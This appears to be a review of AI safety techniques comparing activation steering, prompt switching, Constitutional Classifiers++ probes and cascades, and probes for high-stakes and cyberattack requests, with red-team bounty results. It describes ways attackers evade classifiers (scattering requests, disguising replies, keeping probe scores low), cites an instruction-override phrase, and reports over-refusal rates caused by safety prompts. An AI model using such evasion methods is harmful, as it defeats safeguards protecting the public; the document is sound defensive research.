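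The table gives the AxBench scores. "Seen" means the method had trained on the concept, though not on the test instructions, and "new" means it had not trained on the concept. HyperSteer, an earlier method, uses a network to generate one steering vector from the concept's description. ReFT-r1 learns a separate intervention for each concept, so it has no score for new ones.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, seen | Gemma 2 2B, new | Gemma 2 9B, seen | Gemma 2 9B, new |
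|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| Plain vector | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

FLAS beats prompting in every column, so prompting's lead on AxBench did not reflect a limit on what changing activations can achieve. But on new concepts, FLAS's advantage is 0.253 on the smaller model and only 0.022 on the larger one. Jin and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.968 to 1.060 for the smaller model's result, and if the larger model's result is similarly uncertain, a gap of 0.022 could be chance. Prompting improved much more than FLAS did between the smaller model and the larger one, presumably because the larger model is better at following instructions. Two models from 2024 are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no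 reason to expect steering to have a large advantage on today's much larger models.

FLAS also gives up much of the simplicity that makes steering attractive. Its network has 98 million parameters for the smaller model and 255 million for the larger one, and Jin and colleagues trained it on 16,000 concepts. When trained on 1,900 concepts, it still did worse than prompting. An operator who wants one rule for legal disputes can write a prompt in minutes. The gated systems described so far use simple vectors of the kind that did much worse than prompting.

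### Steering only some of the tokens

In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered every reply with a fixed vector but applied it to only some of the tokens. Their gate selects those tokens, up to a set limit such as half of all tokens. The gate in Conditional Activation Steering instead determines once per request whether to steer.

Their first gate, CFP, measures how well each token's activation aligns with the desired behaviour and steers those below a threshold. The second, CLABS, also takes account of recent tokens. It steers token t with the probability

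pₜ = p₀ + 1.0 · eₜ + 0.2 · ēₜ

limited to the range from 0 to 1. The error eₜ is the amount by which the token's alignment falls short of a target, ēₜ is a running average of the error over roughly the last five tokens, and p₀ is a constant that keeps the gate within its budget. An error of 0.3 raises the probability by 0.3, and a running average of 0.5 adds another 0.1. A reply that has been off target for several tokens therefore gets more steering than one with a single stray word.

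The three tasks were to make text less toxic, more fearful or sadder. Small classifiers measured how far the text moved in the desired direction. Both gates moved it further than a prompt did, except at the smallest budgets. CLABS achieved 89% to 92% of the emotional change that came from steering every token, while steering only about half of them.

To measure side effects, Eshraghi and colleagues applied the same interventions to 200 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark for helpful replies. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the quality of each reply with that of one from the unmodified model, ignoring tone and safety. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the modified reply won, first as judged by GPT-5-mini and then by Sonnet. Both gates steered half the tokens.

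| Task and model | Prompt | All tokens steered | CFP | CLABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxic, Gemma 2 2B | 42.4 / 46.3 | 43.2 / 44.9 | 57.1 / 56.4 | 56.2 / 55.6 |
| Less toxic, Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3 / 47.1 | 43.1 / 45.6 | 57.0 / 56.0 | 56.3 / 55.4 |
| Fearful, Gemma 2 2B | 50.3 / 48.1 | 38.4 / 39.6 | 46.9 / 46.8 | 44.6 / 46.2 |
| Sad, Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1 / 48.4 | 39.0 / 41.2 | 47.5 / 47.9 | 47.1 / 47.6 |

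Steering half the tokens did less harm than steering all of them in every row. It did better than the prompt on toxicity and slightly worse on the emotions.

The toxicity result is less favourable to steering than it looks. On Gemma, a gate that selected half the tokens at random scored 50.1 and 52.3, also well above the prompt. More than half of CFP's lead over the prompt would therefore remain with random selection, and the rest comes from how CFP selects tokens.

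The prompt probably did badly because both models are base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Eshraghi and colleagues refined their prompts over several rounds and argue that any method that beats these prompts goes beyond what prompt engineering can achieve. That may be true for base models, but developers train chatbots to obey system prompts. The published toxicity prompt also ends with an instruction to continue the text that follows. If the AlpacaEval test used the same wording, the instruction was to continue a user's question instead of answering it.

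### How each action fails

A prompt also works by changing activations. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, define the effect of an instruction at one token as

δ = A_with − A_without

where the two terms are the token's activation with and without the instruction in the prompt. If the activation is (3,4) without the instruction and (3,6) with it, then δ is (0,2), exactly what a steering vector of (0,2) would have added. The difference is that the model calculates a new δ for every request and every token, depending on everything else it has read. This is why a prompt can ask for something as specific as the name of an advice service. But if the rest of the text pulls the other way, δ may be too small or point in the wrong direction.

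Eshraghi and colleagues publish examples of such failures. In one, the prompt asked for a sad continuation of "Nothing but net. He got a", and the model wrote about a perfect score on a maths test and proud parents. In another, the prompt strictly forbade profanity, but the text to continue was full of swearing and the model continued in the same style. The router's "insert" mode has a related weakness because it puts the category's instruction at the very start, before the operator's other instructions and the whole conversation. A user can also contradict a prompt, for example by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions.

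A steering vector is not text, so the user cannot contradict it the way they can contradict a prompt. It typically fails by being too strong. When Eshraghi and colleagues steered every token of Gemma's replies away from toxicity, perplexity on the AlpacaEval instructions rose from 23.0 to 41.2, meaning the text became much less natural. The prompt left perplexity almost unchanged at 23.5. Under full steering towards fear, the model replied to "Let's be friends!!" by talking about ghosts and dying alone. None of the AlpacaEval instructions called for less toxicity or more fear, so a false trigger would degrade replies in these ways.

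A safety prompt can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. Dherin and colleagues gave Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, a one-sentence instruction to be helpful and honest and to refuse dangerous requests. The instruction reduced the share of harmful requests the model complied with from 26.5% to 13.8%, but raised the share of harmless requests it refused from 11.6% to 19.6%.

This is an argument for switching prompts instead of always using the strict one. With a perfect detector, which would add the instruction only to harmful requests, the model would comply with 13.8% of harmful requests and refuse 11.6% of harmless ones. Suppose instead that the detector catches 90% of harmful requests and fires on 10% of harmless ones, and that its errors are independent of how the model would respond. The model would then comply with about 15.1% of harmful requests (0.9 × 13.8 + 0.1 × 26.5)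 and refuse about 12.4% of harmless ones. Compared with always using the strict prompt, the operator would avoid most of the refusals that prompt adds and let through slightly more harmful requests. No one has tested this combination, but by this calculation even a moderately accurate detector could make prompt switching worthwhile.

### Does the score measure the steering or the switch?

The same kind of calculation helps to assess Dherin and colleagues' objection to conditional steering. They argue that the published scores of methods such as Conditional Activation Steering measure "the classification accuracy of an external runtime switch", but they offer no experiment of their own to support this.

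Let d be the share of harmful requests on which the detector fires, a the refusal rate when the action runs and u the refusal rate when it does not. If the detected and missed requests are otherwise alike, the system's refusal rate is

R = d · a + (1 − d) · u

Lee and colleagues report refusal rates for Hermes 2 Pro of 19.3% without steering (u), 98.0% with the vector on every prompt (a) and 83.3% with the gate (R), which gives a d of about 0.81. A perfect gate would have added 14.7 percentage points to the refusal rate, while a perfect vector would have added only 1.6. The objection is right for this model, since the detector causes almost all the remaining error.

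It does not hold for every model. For Danube 3 4B, the three rates are 46.2%, 77.1% and 69.8%, and d is about 0.76. A perfect gate would have added 7.3 points and a perfect vector about 17.5, so the vector was the larger problem. Davaripour's shutdown experiment shows the same problem in a more extreme form.

The objection is therefore strongest when the action is easy. Most models refuse reliably when pushed hard enough, so the score depends on the detector. This also explains why Bosco and Srinivasan could replace steering with a fixed refusal message with no loss in performance. The action matters much more when the reply has to contain something specific. On AxBench, with no detector involved, changing only the intervention raised Gemma 2 2B's score from 0.178 to 1.025.

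The objection also applies to Eshraghi and colleagues' comparison of gates, but for a different reason. They deliberately gave every gate the same vector and strength, so differences between gates can only come from which tokens each one selects. That is a sound way to study gates, but it cannot show that steering works better than a prompt.

Dherin and colleagues propose to do without a separate detector. They adjust the safety instruction itself until it has a strong effect on harmful requests and almost none on harmless ones. They measure its strength as

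λ = (A_with · A_without) / (A_without · A_without)

which is 33/25, or 1.32, in the example with (3,4) and (3,6). A value of 1 means little or no effect, as long as the two activations point in nearly the same direction. The best version lowered compliance with harmful requests by 3.9 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by 4.0, compared with the original instruction. But it consists of optimised numbers instead of words, so it needs access to the model and an auditor cannot read it. A version that kept the original sentence and added a string of ordinary tokens improved the two rates by 2.8 and 3.6 points. Dherin and colleagues did not compare either version with conditional steering, so their objection does not show that their own method is better.

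### A fair test of the two actions

No published experiment appears to give gated steering and prompt switching the same detector. Lee and colleagues and Eshraghi and colleagues compared steering with prompts that were always on. AxBench uses no detector for either method, so it is the best available evidence about the actions themselves, but it tests adding a concept rather than enforcing a rule. Together, these studies make a well-written prompt the safer default for a model that follows instructions well, especially if the reply has to say something particular. They do not show which action would more reliably enforce a narrow rule, like the charity's, against a determined user.

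A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers would run one detector on a set of requests and generate two replies to each flagged request, one with a steering vector and one with an inserted prompt. The difference between the two actions' overall success rates would be d · (a₁ − a₂), where d is the share of requests flagged and a₁ and a₂ are the actions' success rates on the flagged requests. Missed requests would cancel out, and neither action could look better because of a better detector.

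The test would need a chat model that obeys system prompts, and a vector and a prompt that had been tuned about equally. Dherin and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed on whether to test steering with or without a safety instruction, so it would be useful to include a third reply that combined steering with the new prompt. The researchers should also report false triggers separately, because two actions that enforce a rule equally well may differ greatly in how much they harm replies to innocent requests, such as a novelist's request for help with a courtroom scene.

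## Constitutional Classifiers++: a probe, a second classifier and a block

The first version of Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic published in 2025, used one language model to screen requests and another to screen replies, and blocked anything either one flagged. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, this system increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on real conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

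Constitutional Classifiers++, published in January 2026, keeps the block but changes the detector. A gated system's refusal rate is R = d · a + (1 − d) · u, where d is the share of harmful requests that the detector catches, a is the refusal rate when the action runs, and u is the refusal rate when it doesn't. A working block makes a equal to 1, so R depends mostly on d.

A block can still fail even when the detector works. Anthropic had the first version red-teamed by paying people to attack the system and report its weaknesses. One report seemed to show a completely successful attack, but a programming error had let through up to 128 tokens of the reply after the classifier flagged it.

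### From written rules to training data

Both versions start from a constitution, a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. On chemical weapons, for example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and replies for both the permitted and forbidden items. Anthropic translates and paraphrases these examples or disguises them with known jailbreak techniques, then trains a smaller Claude model on the labelled results to recognise harmful text.

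The housing charity could write a similar list, with "explaining how deposit schemes work" on one side and "telling a tenant whether to sue" on the other. An auditor could read the list, but only tests would show whether the classifier had learned it. Changing the rules takes longer than editing a system prompt because the developer has to generate new examples and retrain the classifier. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the biology rules for Claude Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the retrained classifier cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%.

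### Reading the reply together with the request

Cunningham and colleagues found two weaknesses in the older design, both caused by checking requests and replies separately. Some attackers scattered a request through harmless-looking text, and the request classifier missed it. Others got the model to word its reply so that it looked harmless when classified without the request.

These disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks suggests that an attacker with a better disguise would lose less accuracy.

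The new design uses an exchange classifier, which reads the request and then rereads the conversation after each batch of tokens in the reply. A scattered request often becomes recognisable once the model starts to put the pieces together, and an evasive reply is easier to recognise next to the question it answers. The exchange classifier needed no special training, because the existing request classifier worked well when it was also given the reply. It used about 50% more compute than the older pair, since a larger model had to read the replies.

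### Cutting the cost with a cascade

A cascade reduces this cost by running the expensive classifier only on exchanges that a cheaper one finds suspicious. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already written down the cost in their 2025 study of probes:

cost = c₁ + f · c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the compute that each stage uses per exchange it checks, and f is the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, both stages were text classifiers. The first was about a third of the size of the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the total is 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of this, which agrees with the share in the paper, so reducing the second stage's compute would save little.

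The final system replaces the first stage with a probe that uses almost no compute. The probe sends 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so total compute falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the previous figure. This again matches the measured reduction.

The final system needs about 40 times less computation than running the original exchange classifier on every exchange. A newer second-stage model and more efficient software reduced computation about threefold, adding a small text classifier as the first stage reduced it by a further factor of 1.8, and replacing that classifier with a probe reduced it by another factor of eight. An operator who already has an efficient classifier should therefore expect a smaller saving. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

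A cascade also creates a new way to miss a harmful request. If the probe escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and the second classifier recognises 97% of those, the system blocks about 95%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who learns to keep the probe's score low never faces the stronger classifier. The probe therefore needs a low threshold for escalation.

### What the probe computes

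At each token t, the probe takes the guarded model's activations from every layer and joins them into one long list, ψₜ. It then computes

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

where W is a list of learned weights, b is a constant and pₜ is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. A raw score zₜ of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and higher scores give higher probabilities. On a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, ψₜ would contain 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, and the probe would need one weight for each.

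A probe takes very little computation by the standards of language models. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would take about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many.

This probe reads every layer, whereas the gate in Conditional Activation Steering reads only one. In tests on recorded attacks, the probe missed about 1.4% when it used every layer and more when it used fewer.

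### Training the probe

Each training exchange has a single label, y, which is 1 if the exchange contains harmful content and 0 if it does not. For the probe, Cunningham and colleagues replaced these labels with graded scores from a text classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4, so the probe learned what counts as harmful partly from that classifier. The original labels worked about as well.

The probe has to score every token so that the system can stop a reply partway through, but a label for the whole exchange does not show where the harm begins. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one later turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared opening, because half of the examples with that opening are labelled harmful.

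The first change to ordinary training is to average the raw scores over a window of 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Averaging scores over a 16-token window makes a long run of moderately suspicious tokens count for more than one alarming word. For example, a reply about a detective novel might name a poison. If the name scores 6 and the other 15 tokens in the window score −4, the average is (15 × −4 + 6)/16 = −3.375, a probability of only about 0.03. Judged alone, the name would have a probability of 0.998 and would trigger a block at almost any threshold. If the reply were instead a set of instructions in which all 16 tokens scored 2, the average would be 2, a probability of 0.88.

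The second change affects the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Each position gets a weight that depends on its averaged score:

L = Σ wₜ · ℓ(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

wₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ e^(z̄ₛ/τ)

Here ℓ is the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction, which is −ln p if the exchange is harmful and −ln(1 − p) if it is harmless. The constant τ, which Cunningham and colleagues set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. The following table shows the calculation for an exchange with three positions.

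| Position | Averaged score | Weight | Loss if harmful | Loss if harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −4 | 0.001 | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| Middle | −2 | 0.007 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| Late | 3 | 0.992 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Total with equal weights | | | 2.06 | 1.06 |
| Total with these weights | | | 0.07 | 3.03 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe was right to score the innocent opening low and the ending high. Equal weights would still produce a large loss because of the opening, but the new weights bring the loss close to zero. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm, and the new weights nearly triple the penalty. The heavier penalty suits a system that blocks, since one false alarm is enough to cut off the rest of a reply.

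Cunningham and colleagues tested each of these changes by training probes without it. The probe with both changes let through the fewest attacks. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of that month's research, reports that removing either one roughly tripled the attack success rate. Windows much shorter or longer than about 16 tokens also did worse.

On real traffic, the probe uses a moving average that gives older tokens steadily less influence, so the server has to store only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores. If each new token had a weight of 1/16, the poison's name would move a running average of −4 to (15/16) × −4 + (1/16) × 6, which is again −3.375.

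### Probes and text classifiers on the same attacks

Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with two text classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had sought information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The training data included no exchanges from these red-teamers. The probe read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4. The larger classifier was a retrained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and the other was about a third of its size. Each detector's threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, so that none could do better simply by flagging more ordinary traffic.

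The probe let through fewer attacks than the smaller text classifier and almost as few as the larger one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Equal refusal rates on general conversations can hide this difference, because few of those conversations are about laboratory work.

A weighted average of the probe's score and the larger text classifier's score did much better than either detector alone. Averaging the scores of the two text classifiers used more compute but helped only modestly. The weights were chosen using the same test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

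The combination probably works because the detectors make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly each pair of detectors ranked the exchanges from least to most suspicious. The probe and the larger text classifier agreed less than the two text classifiers did. When detectors disagree, a high score from one can make up for a low score from the other.

The final system combines them as follows:

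z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Suppose the system blocks any request with a combined score above 0. A student's harmless question about toxins gets 2 from the probe and −4 from the text classifier. The combined score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so the student gets an answer. A disguised request gets 2 from the probe and −1 from the text classifier. The text classifier alone would let it through, but the combined score is 0.65, so the system blocks it.

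However, the text classifier runs only on exchanges that the probe scores high enough to escalate, so it can correct the probe's false positives but not its false negatives. To get the full benefit of both detectors, an operator would have to run both on every exchange and give up most of the saving.

The comparison also does not show that activations reveal something absent from the text. The probe draws on a larger model than either text classifier, and the two text classifiers may agree partly because they had similar training. A fairer test would use a text classifier as large as the guarded model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues included one in their 2025 study, and it detected requests about biological weapons better than the probes did. The best probes performed as well as text classifiers 2% to 9% of the guarded model's size. In that experiment, using activations greatly reduced the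 compute needed for detection but did not make it more accurate.

Constitutional Classifiers++ also tests retraining only the last layer of a copy of the guarded model and reusing the computation from all the earlier layers. This did about as well as a text classifier a quarter of the guarded model's size, while adding only one layer of computation. It is therefore an alternative to both a linear probe and a separate model.

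In both studies, the recorded exchanges came from attackers who were not trying to fool these particular probes. An attacker who knew about a probe might find ways around it that do not appear in the recordings. The 2026 comparison also cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens, so it provides little evidence about much longer ones.

### Red-teaming the complete system

Cunningham and colleagues tested the system against attackers in a bounty programme with rewards of up to $35,000. Participants had to find a single method that made the guarded model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model graded each reply against the details in an unguarded model's answer. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained at least half of that detail on more than five questions, and as a universal jailbreak if it did so on all eight.

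Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak. The table compares the four versions, with computation shown relative to Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older design.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Computation |
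|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5% |

Cunningham and colleagues describe the final system as the most robust of the four, but the vulnerability counts are too small to rank the three newer systems. At the exchange classifier's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.75 vulnerabilities on average, and by chance would produce one or none almost half the time.

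The difference between the older design and the newer ones is better supported. The three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the older system's rate. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement most likely comes from reading the reply together with the request, which all three newer systems do. The probe cut computation about eightfold, with no sign that it made the system easier to break.

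The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the two cascades. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the guarded model makes little difference, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The later participants received sample questions and grading criteria, which should have made them more effective.

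Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. Nobody in the programme found one for the cascade of two text classifiers either, yet experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues do not describe a comparable expert attack on the final system.

Still, this is progress over the first version. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product. Anthropic tested the practical version, which increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, only against automated attacks. It cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to under 5%. Anthropic also mentions that participants in a first-generation bug bounty found one universal jailbreak. In the 2026 programme,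 nobody found one for the final system, whose running costs and refusal rate were low enough for practical use.

Anthropic built the system, chose the questions and designed the grading. The UK's AI Security Institute and other outside bodies tested versions of it, but the paper does not report their results separately. All the tests cover one domain of harm, where a developer can write fairly clear lists of forbidden topics. Offensive cybersecurity may be a harder domain. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, known attacks still got past Google DeepMind's cybersecurity detectors more than 1% of the time.

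### What the 0.05% measures

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, in which the system scores real requests without acting on them. Out of every 100,000 requests, the probe escalated about 5,500 and the complete system flagged about 50, or 0.05%. The second stage therefore cleared more than 99% of the requests the probe escalated. Blocking every request the probe escalated would have refused about one request in 18.

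Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as the proportion of all queries refused. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many of the 50 flags were correct, so anywhere from none to all of them could be false triggers. The figure is therefore an upper limit on false triggers as a share of all traffic, and it does not measure misses.

An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users are refused. If 1% of requests concerned chemistry or biology and all the flags were on those requests, the system would refuse 5% of them. The probe tends to flag harmless science, so refusals are probably somewhat concentrated there. *Constitutional Classifiers* likewise found that the first version raised false alarms more noticeably on chemistry questions.

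The new rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% of production traffic that the older design refused when Anthropic rebuilt it for the 2026 comparison. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%, but the two figures measure different things. The older one is the increase over refusals the model already made, and it amounts to 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. The rules in that test also covered only chemical weapons. The exchange classifier and the cascade of two text classifiers refused slightly less than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but the final system uses much less compute.

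### Reading activations without steering

Constitutional Classifiers++ reads activations without changing them, computes a score and stops the reply if the combined score is too high. If activations do reveal intentions that a user's wording conceals, an operator who blocks replies can benefit as much as one who steers activations. The same score could also trigger a new system prompt or a switch to another model, as in Claude Fable 5.

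Steering needs more access to the model than a probe does, because a probe only reads activations, while steering changes them as the model runs. A company that rents out its model could therefore give customers a probe's score without letting them change its activations. The housing charity could use that score to block a request or switch the prompt.

A probe that reads every layer is also awkward to combine with steering, because its score is ready only after the last layer has run, too late to steer that pass. Steering could start at the next token, but the stored activations for the earlier text would remain unsteered. A gate in an early layer avoids this delay but loses the accuracy that Cunningham and colleagues gained by reading all the layers. Blocking can use a probe that reads every layer, because the server can wait for the score before it shows the token.

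Whatever action a detection triggers, an operator who can read activations has good reason to use both kinds of detector, since together they caught more attacks than either did alone. An operator without that access can still use a text classifier that reads the request and reply together, with a smaller classifier screening first to save computation. This was the third system in Anthropic's comparison. It used eight times as much computation as the final one, but the red-team results do not show that it was easier to break.

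## Reading activations or reading text: other detectors tested

Compared with a detector that reads text, one that reads activations could need less computation, recognise a meaning that the wording disguises, and show what the model is about to do. Anthropic's tests of Constitutional Classifiers++ support the saving in computation but leave the other two possibilities open, and they cover only a few kinds of weapon. Further evidence comes from probes for high-stakes conversations, Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests, and a short safety question that Anthropic asks Claude after it has replied.

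### Probes for high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. These include questions about medical treatment but not arguments about where to have dinner. The tenant's question about suing her landlord would probably count.

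For training, McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o invent pairs of situations, such as a chemical plant dumping waste at sea and a school composting project, and then write messages that people in those situations might send. The roughly 8,000 messages vary in language, length and tone, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising anxious people. A classifier that only counted words still labelled 88.9% of the training messages correctly, and they removed the messages that were easiest to classify from telltale words.

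The test conversations came from six other collections, including doctors' reports, social media posts about mental health and requests meant to provoke harmful replies. GPT-4o labelled these too, and half of each test set was high-stakes. When the researchers labelled a sample by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time but with each other only 78% of the time. The category is therefore vague, so even a very good detector would disagree with some of the labels.

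The main probe reads one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Since the layer produces a separate activation hₜ for every token, the probe has to combine them into one score. The simplest method is to score each token and take the average. An attention probe learns which tokens should count most:

score = Σ wₜ · (u·hₜ)

wₜ = e^(q·hₜ) / Σₛ e^(q·hₛ)

Here u and q are learned lists of weights. The product u·hₜ is the token's score, and q·hₜ determines its share of the total. Suppose three tokens score −1, −1 and 4, and their values of q·hₜ are 0, 0 and 2. The last token's share is 79% and the total is about 2.9, whereas a plain average would be 0.67.

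McKenzie and colleagues compared the probe with text-reading models that had 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They retrained some on the same messages and asked the others whether a conversation was high-stakes. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random high-stakes conversation gets a higher score than a random low-stakes one, so guessing would score 0.5. The probe averaged 0.916, better than the 1-billion-parameter models and similar to those with 8 billion to 12 billion.

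The most useful comparison is with Llama 3.3 70B itself, prompted to read each conversation as text and answer a question about it. If activations revealed something that can't be seen in the text, a probe on this model should score higher than the same model reading text. McKenzie and colleagues report two different averages for the text reader, 0.929 and 0.970, both higher than the probe's. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scored 0.887 and the text reader's two averages were 0.877 and 0.916, so it is unclear which was better.

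The probe's weakness is more obvious at a strict threshold. When each detector could wrongly flag only 1% of low-stakes conversations, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones and the best text reader caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be used alone where false triggers directly affect users.

The attention probe needs about 16,000 operations per token, roughly a millionth of the 16 billion needed by an eight-billion-parameter text classifier. A second pass through Llama 3.3 70B needs 140 billion.

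Combining the detectors recovered some of the lost accuracy. McKenzie and colleagues passed the conversations on which the probe was least certain to a text classifier and averaged the two scores. When they passed 40% of conversations to a retrained Llama 3.1 8B, the combination performed as well as running that classifier on every conversation. But they counted the probe as uncertain when its score was near the median, which makes sense only because half the test conversations were high-stakes. In ordinary traffic, a conversation near the median would usually be harmless, and they advise against using this rule in deployment.

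### Gemini's probes and very long inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes a prompt and do not check its reply. These requests are hard to identify because a programmer looking for weaknesses in her own code may ask much the same thing as an attacker.

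Kramár and colleagues trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, mostly program code. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all the tokens missed 99% of the attacks in these long prompts. The housing charity would have a milder version of this problem if a tenant pasted in her whole tenancy agreement and added one line asking whether to sue, because the agreement's thousands of harmless tokens would outweigh the few in her question.

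The attention probe missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts. A long prompt can dilute the weight on an important token. In the three-token example, that token had 79% of the weight, but if there are 899,999 other tokens, each with a q·h of 0, its weight falls below 0.001%.

Taking the highest token score instead of the average causes the opposite error, false alarms on long prompts. Suppose a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. A harmless prompt would then trigger the detector 0.1% of the time at 1,000 tokens and 59% of the time at 900,000 tokens. One of the Gemini probes that used the maximum flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

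The design that Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests applies attention within a moving ten-token window and takes the highest window score. If the important token from the example shares a window with nine harmless tokens that each score −1, it gets 45% of the weight and the window scores about 1.25, regardless of the prompt's length. As in Constitutional Classifiers++, the window also limits the influence of a single odd token.

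The table gives error rates in per cent. Kramár and colleagues searched through about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to improve programs. The last three rows show Gemini models that read the prompt as text and classify it by following written instructions.

| Detector | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
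|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 13.6 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 14.2 |
| Attention probe | 0.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe with moving window | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Probe found by AlphaEvolve | 1.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 11.3 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.2 | 55.4 | 27.4 | 10.6 | 41.8 |
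| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 13.4 | 20.9 | 10.6 | 33.9 |

The linear probe that used the highest running average missed few attacks of any kind, but flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The moving window solved most of the problem with long prompts without raising so many false alarms. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but made training 22 times as expensive. Detectors that read text can also fail on long prompts, where Flash Lite missed more than half of the attacks.

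Inputs can differ from the training data in ways other than length. The moving-window probe missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations. Flash missed about half as many. Lee and colleagues tested the similarity gate of Conditional Activation Steering on short, single requests, so their results don't show how it would handle longer inputs or attacks that develop over several turns.

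Kramár and colleagues compared the detectors by a weighted error that counted false triggers on ordinary traffic ten times as much as misses. In their results table, the language models Flash (2.04%) and Pro (2.21%) had lower errors than every probe, although they write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models. The moving-window probe had an error of 2.64% and Flash Lite 3.71%. The probes still did well for their cost, which was less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of running the language models.

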